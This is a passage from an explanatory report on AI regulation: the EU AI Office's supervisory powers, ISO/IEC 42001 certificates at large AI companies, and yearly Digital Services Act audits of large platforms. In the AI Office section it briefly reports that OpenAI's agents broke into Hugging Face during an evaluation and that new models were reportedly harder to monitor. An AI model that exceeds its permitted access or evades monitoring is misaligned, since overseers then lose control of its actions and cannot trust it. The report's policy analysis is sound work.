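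The AI Office is also responsible when a system is, or is integrated into, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act, regardless of who made the model. A tool that ranks applicants inside LinkedIn, a designated platform, would therefore come under the AI Office. Read literally, the article attaches the four exceptions only to the rule on models, so they do not apply here. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so ChatGPT now qualifies under both rules.

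The AI Office's competence covers providers and any deployers in the same corporate group. An unrelated employer that uses the CV-ranking tool remains under its national authority. If the tool unfairly disadvantages older applicants, the national authority can investigate how the employer used it, while the AI Office investigates how the provider built it.

The AI Office can demand information, order access to a system, question staff and inspect premises, but only in the EU. For a firm that develops its models in California, orders for access will probably matter more than inspections. The office can also make a firm's promises legally binding and impose fines. If a firm does not comply, the office can add periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of the firm's average daily income or turnover for each day it fails to do so.

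### An assessment under Article 75

The AI Office is also responsible for outside assessments of the systems it supervises. This role mainly covers biometrics, because most listed uses require only internal control and the first exception excludes AI in regulated products unless the system is part of a designated platform or search engine.

Suppose a large firm offers an online service that compares faces in stadium footage with photographs of banned supporters, a use that national law allows. The firm built the service on its own general-purpose model and sells no cameras or other equipment.

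1. **Classification.** The service performs remote biometric identification, so it is high-risk. None of the four exceptions applies, and the AI Office is therefore responsible.
2. **Procedure.** The necessary harmonised standards are not available, and the Commission has adopted no common specifications. The firm must use Annex VII.
3. **Application.** The firm applies to the Commission. A provider that used another company's model would normally apply to a notified body of its own choice.
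4. **Assessor.** The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which needs the codes for remote biometric identification and for systems based on general-purpose models.
5. **Assessment.** The body carries out the Annex VII assessment on the Commission's behalf. The firm pays it directly. If the body works badly, the Commission can withdraw the task at once.
6. **After sale.** The firm reports serious incidents to the AI Office, while the national authority supervises the stadium operators that use the service.

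In December 2026 the firm would probably have got no further than the fourth step, because no notified body was available. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) provided that the Commission would carry out these assessments and "may" entrust them to notified bodies. The enacted text replaces "may" with "shall", so the AI Office cannot have anything assessed until member states designate assessors.

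The fourth step would be more complicated if the firm intended to sell the service to the police. Under Article 43, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body for biometric systems intended for law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities. The omnibus does not specify how that rule fits with the Commission's duty to entrust assessments to designated notified bodies.

Having the Commission choose the assessor is better than the usual arrangement, in which the provider both chooses and pays the assessor, because a notified body that wants more of this work has to satisfy the Commission. This does not affect systems assessed under internal control, such as the CV-ranking tool.

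### Arguments over central supervision

The main argument for Article 75 is that one authority can examine the model and the product together. The Commission already has sole responsibility for enforcing the Act's rules on general-purpose models. If a new version of a model makes a recruitment tool less fair to women, the Commission's AI Office can ask the same firm about both. A national authority could examine the tool but would have no power over the model. Central supervision also lets a firm deal with one authority instead of authorities in 27 countries, and it saves each country from hiring its own specialists. National supervision was also incomplete, since six of those countries still had no authority in June.

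For AI inside large platforms, lawmakers also wanted consistency with the Digital Services Act, which the Commission enforces against the same firms. Officials examining the AI are to start from the platforms' risk assessments and yearly audits under that act. But a recital lets officials use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the firm agrees, which a firm under suspicion has little reason to do. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, sees the main gap as institutional and recommends that the two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments.

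Critics doubt that the AI Office has enough people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36 in July. A *New York Times* report in September put the AI safety unit at about 40. These people work mainly on models, and supervising products will require more staff. In its proposal, the Commission estimated that its new tasks, including an EU-level sandbox, would need 53 full-time posts. It planned to fill 15 by moving existing staff, which leaves 38 to fund and recruit. The enacted law calls for adequate resources but leaves funding to the normal budget procedure.

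Political pressure is harder to remedy by hiring. The Act requires national authorities to work independently and impartially. The AI Office is part of a Commission department, and its superiors also have to consider trade, industrial policy and relations with Washington. According to the same *New York Times* report, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. Governments can pressure a national authority too, especially where a large firm employs many people. But if a firm wins over the Commission, no other supervisor in the EU can act against it as a provider.

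Central supervision also puts more distance between the regulator and the people affected. A national authority that suspects a provider of breaking the rules must send a reasoned request through its country's single point of contact, and the AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list of these contacts had only eight entries in March.

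Central supervision seems the better choice for systems built on a firm's own model, because national authorities could not easily examine the model. The case is weaker for a third party's tool that runs inside a large platform, because the AI Office gains no special insight into the tool's model and a national employment or equality authority may know more about the harm.

### What the AI Office had done by December 2026

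The AI Office has not yet supervised compliance with the high-risk requirements, which do not apply until December 2027. Article 75 already allows it to enforce the Act's prohibitions against the providers it supervises. Since 2 December 2026, those prohibitions have covered certain systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

Its most visible work has been on AI models. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand access to these models, days after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. The incident was a difficult first case because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's party, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

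In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

In an open letter, The Future Society, two other organisations and several politicians and researchers urged EU leaders to have the Commission follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what companies report about their computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on the companies' own declarations. As far as public reports show, the AI Office had not fined a company or ordered a system off the market by early December.

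## ISO/IEC 42001 certificates at large AI companies

AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all advertise certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, which ISO and the IEC published in December 2023. The certificates are voluntary and separate from assessment under the AI Act, for which providers are still waiting for standards and notified bodies. The think tank CEPA sees the standard becoming "AI's first global trust mark", because a certificate lets a firm show corporate customers that an outside auditor has examined how it manages AI.

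### What the standard requires

LRQA's *ISO 42001 Interactive Compliance Checklist*, a certifier's guide, lists the standard's seven clauses of requirements: context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. The vendor of the CV-ranking software would first decide which of its activities the management system covers. Its managers would adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff would assess the risks, including the effects on applicants, and choose measures to reduce them. The vendor would then have to follow its own plans, audit itself, review the results and correct any problems.

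The standard calls these measures *controls*. Its Annex A lists them in nine groups, which include data, the life cycle of AI systems, and relationships with suppliers and customers. A firm does not have to adopt every control, but it records which ones it includes and excludes in a *statement of applicability*, as the compliance-software company Hyperproof explains. *ISO/IEC 42001*, Google Cloud's page on its own certificate, states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

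To interpret a certificate, a buyer therefore needs both the scope statement, which identifies the activities that the auditors examined, and the statement of applicability. ServiceNow, a business-software company, publishes its scope in a footnote. Its certificate covers the management system behind its AI agents and tools, "in the role of an AI producer and AI provider", under a statement of applicability dated 22 August 2025. If ServiceNow used AI to screen its own job applicants, the certificate would probably not cover that use, because the company would be acting in a different role. The footnote also doesn't list the controls that the company left out.

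### How certification works

Sensiba's *ISO/IEC 42001*, an audit firm's guide for applicants, sets out a timetable of about eight months. In the first four months, the applicant documents its processes, collects evidence and audits itself. In the fifth, an outside auditor carries out stage 1 of the audit, reviewing the design of the management system and checking that its main documents exist. In stage 2, which takes up to three months, the auditor examines the controls and processes themselves. The certificate is valid for three years. The certifier carries out a surveillance audit in each of the first two years and a recertification audit before the certificate expires.

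Much of the evidence consists of records. Standards Australia tells firms to expect to keep risk and impact assessments, proof of staff competence, monitoring data, event logs and other documents. An auditor of the CV-ranking vendor might pick a release from last March and ask for its risk assessment, its test results and the name of the manager who approved it.

A large firm with existing procedures can move faster. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that IBM completed the process in under three months, with no non-conformities (failures to meet a requirement).

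Some announcements make a routine check sound like a new certification. In 2026 Microsoft announced the "recertification" of Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office work, a year after the first certificate. Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* identifies this as a surveillance audit, which fits the three-year certification cycle, with full renewal due around March 2028.

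Auditors cannot read every record, so they check a sample and may find no problems even when there have been a fair number of failures. If the CV-ranking vendor released 400 updates in a year and skipped the required bias test for 20 of them, an auditor who checked ten at random would have a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong. Checking 50 would reduce that chance to about 6%. Auditors can improve the odds by choosing the riskiest updates, but the number of days they have still limits how many they can check.

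### Accreditation and ISO/IEC 42006

ISO does not inspect companies or award certificates, and ISO/IEC 42001 leaves certification arrangements to others. A consultancy with no knowledge of AI could therefore issue an "ISO/IEC 42001 certificate". Buyers can guard against this by checking whether an accreditation body has examined the certifier. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a page of answers for customers, names its certifier as Schellman, which is accredited by the American body ANAB. ANAB belongs to the International Accreditation Forum, so other countries with a member body recognise Schellman's certificates.

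Microsoft's certifier, Mastermind, is accredited by another American body, the International Accreditation Service (IAS). The United States thus has more than one accreditor for this work, whereas EU law allows each member state only one. Companies sometimes confuse the roles. Microsoft called Mastermind "ISO-accredited" in an announcement, although ISO does not accredit any organization.

Accreditation bodies already had a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, for organizations that certify management systems. In July 2025, ISO published a supplement for AI, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025). According to the British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria because the market is new.

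The supplement sets generic and specific requirements for technical competence, and certifiers must demonstrate their staff's knowledge and experience. Other clauses cover conflicts of interest, remote audits, the scope of certification, surveillance, and the suspension of certificates. A binding annex governs audit time, which matters because certifiers compete for clients and the easiest way to quote a lower price is to spend fewer days on the audit. Another annex gives worked examples of how to calculate audit time.

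AWS, Google Cloud, Anthropic and Microsoft 365 Copilot all obtained their first certificates before the international standard for this kind of audit was published in final form, though their auditors may have been thoroughly competent. Accreditation also began at different times in different countries. The United Kingdom's accreditation service accredited its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, BSI, in January 2026. By March, BSI had accreditation from the American, British and Dutch bodies (BSI, 2026).

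### The six firms' certificates

AWS was the first of the six to be certified, in November 2024 (Patil, *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*). Google Cloud announced its certificate in December (Manfra, 2024, *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*), and Anthropic followed in January 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Microsoft announced a certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot in March (Bell, 2025, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*) and added a second in July (Microsoft, 2025). The table also draws on OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page and the IBM announcement, neither of which gives a certification date.

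| Firm | Announced | Certifier and accreditor | Stated scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | November 2024 | Schellman, ANAB | Initially Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe |
| Google Cloud | December 2024 | Described as accredited, not named | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Anthropic | January 2025 | Schellman, ANAB | Anthropic's AI management system, with no products named |
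| Microsoft (first certificate) | March 2025 | Mastermind, IAS | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, with Copilot Studio added later |
| Microsoft (second certificate) | July 2025 | Mastermind, IAS | Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot |
| IBM | Not given | Schellman, ANAB | Granite language models |
| OpenAI | Not given | Not given | Consumer and business AI products and models, as AI producer and AI provider |

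Schellman certified at least three of the six firms. Oracle also used it to certify several separate AI management systems. A shared certifier should make these firms' certificates easier to compare, but any weakness in its methods would affect all of them.

Most of the stated scopes leave out AI that affects very large numbers of people. Google's scope does not list its search engine or YouTube's recommendations. Microsoft's two certificates do not mention the tools that rank applicants inside LinkedIn, and AWS's certificate covers cloud services but not Amazon's online store. These systems may undergo other reviews, but a customer cannot assume that a certificate covers them because the parent company's name is on it.

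The scope of Anthropic's certificate is harder to determine. Anthropic lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products and refers people with questions about its consumer products to another page. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has an entry for ISO/IEC 42001 but shows no scope. A user of the free Claude app would need to see the certificate itself to find out whether it covers the app.

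OpenAI states the widest scope and gives the least information to support it. It writes that it "maintains" certifications for information security and privacy, but for ISO/IEC 42001 it writes only that it "maintains" an AI management system. A badge on the same page reads "ISO 42001 Certified". The page lists its badges under the heading "Our accreditations", although certificates are not accreditations and one of the badges is for a self-assessment. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table of which products each audit covers, omits ISO/IEC 42001. The introduction to its *Trust Portal* names four other ISO standards but not this one. Both deal mainly with security and privacy, which may explain the omissions, but a buyer still has reason to ask for the certificate.

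Microsoft discloses the most about its audits. Its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* directs customers to an online portal for both the certificate and the audit report. AWS customers can get the company's certificates through their accounts, Google Cloud's certificate is in a public database run for the International Accreditation Forum, and Anthropic puts its certificate in its Trust Center. None of the six firms' pages on the certificate offers a statement of applicability (SoA) expressly for ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI's portal lists an "ISO SoA" without naming the standard. Outsiders can therefore often confirm that a certificate exists but not learn which controls the firm excluded.

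### What a certificate establishes

In an earlier example, CV-ranking software shortlisted 20% of men and 12% of women. The vendor's risk assessment might identify sex discrimination as a risk, and its managers might decide, with written reasons, to accept a gap of up to ten percentage points. Staff might then test each version, record the eight-point gap, and get the responsible manager's approval to release it. An auditor who finds all this in order can properly certify the vendor. The certificate shows that someone was responsible, that the vendor knew about the gap, and that it followed a procedure to accept it, but not that the gap is fair or even lawful.

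If the managers had instead set the limit at five points and staff had released the same software without telling them, the auditor should report a non-conformity, although applicants would be no worse off than in the first case. ISO/IEC 42001 itself sets no maximum gap.

EY's *AI assessments* distinguishes governance assessments, which examine policies, processes and staff, from performance assessments, which measure qualities such as accuracy and non-discrimination. EY counts an audit against ISO/IEC 42001 as a governance assessment that can also be a conformity assessment, because the auditor compares the firm's governance with a standard.

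Marketing often claims more than this. Manfra wrote that Google Cloud's certificate should make customers more confident that its AI services satisfy industry standards for "quality, safety, and ethical considerations". A management-system audit does not support so broad a claim about the services. By contrast, the small print on EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* for Google Cloud under ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, disclaims any assurance about the organisation's performance, citing the limits of sample-based assessment. It also does not authorise the labelling of products or services. Although that certificate covers a different standard, the same limits apply to sample-based audits of AI management.

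IBM announced that the certificate covers the management system for its Granite models, but also quoted one of its vice-presidents on certification "for our flagship Granite models". TechRepublic's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* then described the models themselves as certified and attributed the certification to ISO. Someone who read only that article could easily think that ISO had tested the models.

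A management-system certificate can also remain valid when the product changes substantially. Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test* reports that, after Copilot's first certification, Microsoft made GPT-5 the default model and offered Anthropic's Claude models as an option. The 2026 audit still recorded no non-conformities and no suggestions for improvement. This is reasonable for an audit of procedures, since Microsoft reviews the security and privacy of outside model suppliers before using their models. However, customers cannot learn from it whether Copilot's answers became more or less accurate. Under the AI Act, by contrast, replacing the model in a high-risk system might require a new conformity assessment.

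An AI company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not cover its customers. AWS tells customers that they are not "automatically certified by association", and Microsoft tells those who want their own certificate to hire an assessor. For example, if an employer left salary files open to all its staff, Copilot could show those files to any employee who asked. Microsoft's certificate would not be evidence that the employer had set its permissions correctly.

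### Why the certificate gives no presumption of conformity

EN 18286, the European standard on quality management under the AI Act, overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001. Both require a policy, assigned responsibilities, competent staff, procedures for managing risks and data, and regular reviews. A firm certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could therefore reuse its training records and internal audit programme for EN 18286.

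ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 serve different purposes. Microsoft describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a structured way to manage AI's risks and opportunities, "balancing innovation with governance". EN 18286 is designed for compliance with the EU AI Act. Under the Act, a provider of high-risk systems must, for example, be ready to report a serious incident to the authorities within the legal deadline. It must also apply quality management to every high-risk system it provides, whereas a firm seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can leave a high-risk system, such as CV-ranking software, out of scope.

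The Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001 in the Official Journal as a harmonised standard for the AI Act, so following it gives no presumption of conformity. The standard's name may now cause confusion, because Slovenia's standards institute lists it as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 (SIST, 2026). "EN" means that it is also a European standard, not that the Commission has cited it under the AI Act. A provider can still offer its certificate as evidence of orderly management, but must separately show that it meets each part of Article 17.

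### Whether the certificate is worth having

Supporters of the certificate can argue that it lacks alternatives. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules, and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, has no comparable official certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 gives buyers in many countries a common minimum to ask for. It can also help a firm that has been managing AI informally become more organized. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, told CEPA that standards had given the company a structure for managing AI risks, data security and privacy.

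A sceptic might object that firms can earn the certificate through good paperwork. A firm chooses the scope, justifies its own controls, sets its own limits and can rehearse before the certifier arrives. EY tested Copilot's features against the standard before Mastermind issued the certificate, and the security firm Coalfire assessed Google Cloud against it. Rehearsal is legitimate, because one purpose of a management system is to correct weaknesses. But a clean audit after such preparation gives little information about how well the firm works when it isn't expecting an auditor.

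The published audit results do not show whether certification makes AI systems safer. IBM reported no non-conformities in its first audit, AWS no findings in its 2025 surveillance audit, and Microsoft a clean result in 2026. Firms have little reason to publicise a bad audit, so these results are not a fair sample. The announcements also include no before-and-after measurements, such as error rates or the number of harmful incidents. Microsoft comes closest to describing an effect. Between audits, it added a structured method for identifying harms before release, concentrated senior oversight on the systems with the greatest impact, and consolidated its review steps to reduce duplicated work. These changes may have made Copilot safer, but the audit did not measure this.

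The sceptic's objections justify reading the certificate narrowly, but an accredited certificate is still reasonable evidence that a firm has assigned responsibility for AI risks and keeps records that others can check. It is probably more informative about a small, unfamiliar vendor than about Microsoft, whose customers can also consult its audit reports and other published material. But small vendors may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors. CEPA expects many companies to seek both ISO certification and conformity with the European standards, which is much easier for large firms.

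## Yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is voluntary, but Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, TikTok and X must also undergo an outside audit every year. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU regulation on online services, requires one for each platform or search engine that the Commission has designated as very large, meaning it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Platforms published the first round of reports in late 2024 and the second in late 2025, and they have published most of the third.

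Much of what the auditors check is AI, although the act is not a law on AI. Platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products a user sees, and offer a version that does not profile the user. They must also label advertisements and keep a public archive of them. The broadest duties are in Articles 34 and 35. A platform must assess the systemic risks that arise from its design, its algorithms or the way people use it, and then reduce them (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). These risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, children and mental health. The two articles can also cover a chatbot or image generator inside a platform.

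### How an audit works

The platform chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. Article 37 requires the auditor to have the necessary expertise and no conflict of interest. The auditor must not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters for 12 months before and after the audit, and its fee must not depend on the result. It also may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed rules and requires the platform to check that the auditor meets these conditions. No accreditation body checks this, unlike in management system certification.

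Before the audit starts, the platform describes its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to measure its compliance. It must then give the auditor access to the necessary data, computer systems, test environments, staff and premises, and explain its algorithms.

For each duty, the auditor estimates the *audit risk*, which is the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion. It depends on how likely a breach is to arise (inherent risk), how likely the platform's controls are to miss it (control risk), and how likely the auditor is to miss it too (detection risk). Financial auditors often multiply the three, though the regulation does not require this. Suppose a breach of the advertising rules has a 60% chance of arising and the platform's controls have a 50% chance of missing it. The chance of an uncorrected breach is then 30%. To keep the chance of overlooking one below 3%, the auditor must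 catch more than 90% of uncorrected breaches.

The audit aims for *reasonable assurance*, which the regulation defines as a "high but not absolute" level. The auditor must test the platform's controls and analyse information about its compliance with every duty. The auditor must run experiments on the algorithms themselves only if it has reasonable doubts or considers tests necessary, so it can otherwise approve a recommender system without experimenting on it.

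For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

- *Positive* means that the platform complied.
- *Positive with comments* means that it complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the platform's benchmarks.
- *Negative* means that it did not comply.

If the auditor cannot reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance, it must explain why. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the platform's legal duties negative.

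The platform has one month to respond to the auditor's recommendations in an *audit implementation report*, and must justify rejecting any of them. It must publish this report and the audit report within three months of receiving the latter, but may remove confidential information. Google's second audits covered June 2024 to May 2025 and were published in late November 2025, when the conduct they described was 6 to 18 months old.

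### Results of the three rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 reports from the second round with those from the first. KPMG, one of the main auditors under the act, found that the share of positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79%, while negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6%. The results varied greatly by duty.

| Duty, second round | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
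|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a recommender's main parameters | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Offer a recommender without profiling | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |
| Label advertisements | 63% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| Protect minors | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Tell people who report illegal content what was decided | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

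The improvement is probably smaller than the totals suggest. The overall percentages add up to 100 without the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, so those duties aren't counted. The second round also included four platforms that were not in the first. X went from several negative conclusions to none after it changed auditors, even though it had refused to carry out the first auditor's recommendations on systemic risk.

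The overall opinions contain even less information. In the second round, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion. Google's services had about 70 audited duties each. If every duty had an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, about 99% of such services would receive a negative overall opinion, and with a 1% chance, about half would.

Google made a similar complaint in its *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), arguing that the rule gives an inaccurate picture because its services complied with 94% of their duties. The complaint is fair, but the 94% figure is not much more useful, because a missing translation counts as much as a failure to protect children.

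The table below shows how the six firms did in the second round. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Only X and the marketplace AliExpress changed auditors afterwards.

| Firm | Auditor | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google (five services) | EY | 305 duties positive, 26 with comments, 21 negative; each service negative overall |
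| Meta (Facebook, Instagram) | Big Four firm | No overall opinion, because of Commission investigations |
| Microsoft (LinkedIn, Bing) | Big Four firm | Both negative overall |
| Amazon (online store) | Big Four firm | Negative overall |
| TikTok | Big Four firm | Negative overall |
| X | FTI Consulting in 2024, BDO in 2025 | No duty negative, but negative overall |

Google received negative conclusions for problems such as a missing summary of one Google Shopping policy and missing translations at Google Maps and YouTube. It had corrected 18 of the 21 problems by the time it responded, and nine of those corrections dealt with findings from the first audit. This is good evidence that audits can get a large firm to fix specific, easily described faults.

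KPMG reports that BDO reached no negative conclusion on any of X's duties but gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of Commission investigations. Meta's auditor gave no overall opinion for the same reason. Under the regulation, an overall opinion is negative only if at least one conclusion is negative, so BDO's opinion is hard to reconcile with the text.

No comparable totals for the third round had appeared by early December 2026. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains that the audits now also cover a code of conduct on disinformation for the platforms that signed it, and that auditors can use the Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors as a benchmark. In one of the new reports, FTI Consulting found Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital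 Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Pornhub had again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy, but FTI rejected the argument.

### A duty that is easy to audit

Auditors can check some requirements by counting, as EY did with YouTube's missing translations. Article 14(6) requires platforms to publish their terms in the official languages of all the member states where they offer their services. EY checked 33 sets of YouTube terms against the EU's 24 official languages. Of these, 23 sets were unavailable in two languages and one was unavailable in 16.

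EY would reach a negative conclusion if it found an error of more than 5%, if a control had failed to work for more than 5% of the period, or if there was some other serious problem. Nearly three quarters of YouTube's sets of terms lacked at least one required language version, but only 62 of the 792 required versions were missing, or about 8%. If the 23 sets that lacked two languages had each lacked only one, that figure would have been 4.9%. YouTube could then have passed if EY counted missing versions, even though nearly three quarters of the sets would still have been incomplete.

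YouTube published the worst set of terms in all 24 languages in June 2025. EY recommended that it publish the other 23 sets in their missing languages by the end of February 2026. Google replied that it was working to this timetable, but it did not agree to translate the terms. It promised only to assess them and act "to the extent necessary and appropriate".

A 5% threshold also allows many errors on a large platform. If a platform sends ten million decisions a year to people who reported content, half a million can be faulty without exceeding the threshold.

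### A duty that is hard to audit

FTI's first audit of X dealt with a much less definite duty. When a platform assesses systemic risks, Article 34(2) requires it to consider a list of factors that includes its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data. FTI used this list as a criterion and examined whether X had analysed how each factor affected the risks.

Albert describes basic gaps in X's analysis of all four. X claimed to have assessed the risks from its use of data separately but did not produce the assessment. Under its policy "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. FTI also criticised X for counting this policy only as a way to reduce risk, and expected it to consider whether leaving the posts online creates risk.

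FTI reached negative conclusions on both the assessment and the reduction of risks, the only such conclusions in the first round. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) praises FTI for documenting these failings while the Commission was investigating the same duties. FTI's report, which X (2024) published, leaves out duties for which FTI lacked the evidence to reach any level of assurance.

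X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation, the uncertain meaning of the law, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation. The law allows a platform to change auditors, and some other EU audit rules require it from time to time. But the audit itself puts little pressure on a platform that can reject an unwelcome finding and then replace the auditor.

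Albert points out that even FTI's audit mostly found gaps in procedure and documentation. X could have answered much of the criticism by writing a thorough analysis of its recommender system, without changing what users saw.

### Where auditors and the Commission differ

The Commission also investigates these platforms itself and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The table compares its findings with what auditors had concluded on the same subjects. Firms can still contest preliminary findings.

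| Firm and subject | Auditors | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, scam advertisements | No conclusion on systemic risk in 2024 and no overall opinion in 2025 | Preliminary breach, December 2026 |
| TikTok, recommendation feed | No conclusion on systemic risk in 2024 | Preliminary breach, November 2026 |
| TikTok, data for researchers | No negative conclusion for any platform in 2025 | Preliminary breach, October 2025 |
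| X, advertising archive | No conclusion in 2025 on duties under investigation | Part of a €120 million fine, December 2025 |
| X, systemic risk | Negative in 2024, no conclusion in 2025 | Still investigating in December 2025 |

Audits rarely contradict the European Commission's findings openly, mainly because the auditors usually said nothing on issues the Commission was pursuing. Meta is the clearest case. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission says that millions of scam advertisements produced billions of views in the EU. It preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the tactics scammers use, such as AI-generated videos or images of public figures appearing to recommend investments. The risk remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly risk assessments. An auditor with access to Meta's systems could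 have warned the public about it two years earlier.

Another limitation is that the audits' conclusions on recommender systems do not cover whether a feed causes harm. The Commission's proceedings against TikTok cover negative effects of its design and algorithms, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. In November 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding of breach (European Commission, 2026; Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). Yet no platform received a negative conclusion on its recommender systems in the 2025 audits. The two results are compatible because the recommender duties in KPMG's comparison concern what platforms tell users and which options they offer. A platform can explain its feed clearly, provide an alternative without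 profiling, and still recommend harmful videos one after another. Such harm falls under the audit of systemic risks, which has the fewest firm conclusions.

Auditors often found fault with how platforms tell people about their decisions on reports of illegal content. In October 2025, the European Commission also raised concerns about Meta's procedures for reports and complaints. On 30 November 2026, it made Meta's promises to improve these procedures binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

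### The dispute over withheld conclusions

The auditors stay silent during investigations in line with guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also worry about liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

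The first argument is weak. An auditor gives an opinion based on the evidence it has collected, and someone else could always have more evidence. The European Commission's rules also require further tests when there are reasons for doubt, including external signs of risk. An open investigation seems to be such a sign, so it should lead to more testing.

The worry about liability is easier to understand, and the rules allow an auditor to withhold a conclusion if it explains why. But the auditor could still publish what it tested and found. Meta's auditor could have reported how many of a random sample of advertisements were scams and how quickly Meta removed them, and left the legal verdict to the Commission. Albert reports that the Commission had not formally addressed the practice by December 2025.

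### Benchmarks, methods and access

Researchers also object that platforms largely set the standards by which auditors judge them. Auditors of systemic risk mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process, and they tended to recommend clearer policies and more documentation. In a small example of the problem, Google's response promises a summary of a policy's "main elements", with Google's own benchmark determining what counts as a main element.

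The rules are partly at fault because they tell auditors to base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks. An auditor can comment on a poor benchmark but has no official alternative to apply. KPMG attributes the many comments on systemic risk to the law's broad and subjective wording and sees a need for more guidance. That is a reasonable defence of cautious conclusions, but not of failing to measure harms that an auditor could measure, such as how often a new account registered to a 13-year-old receives videos about self-harm.

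It is also hard to learn what auditors did, mainly because some of them do not explain their methods. Albert describes the disclosures as generally vague, and KPMG found that some reports did not consistently say how the auditor had tested each duty. Without this information, a reader cannot tell whether a positive conclusion about a recommender system rests on an experiment or on an interview with the people who run it. Platforms can also remove confidential passages, though some removals do little harm, such as that of a page of general information in Google's response, which is blank because it contained personal data.

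Auditors rely heavily on what the platform tells them. The first audit report on YouTube, which Google published, opens with management's statement on YouTube's compliance. The regulation recognises the risk of a platform misleading its auditor, and its definition of a misstatement includes errors in the test environment the platform provides. An auditor can reduce this risk by comparing results from the test environment with what ordinary user accounts receive.

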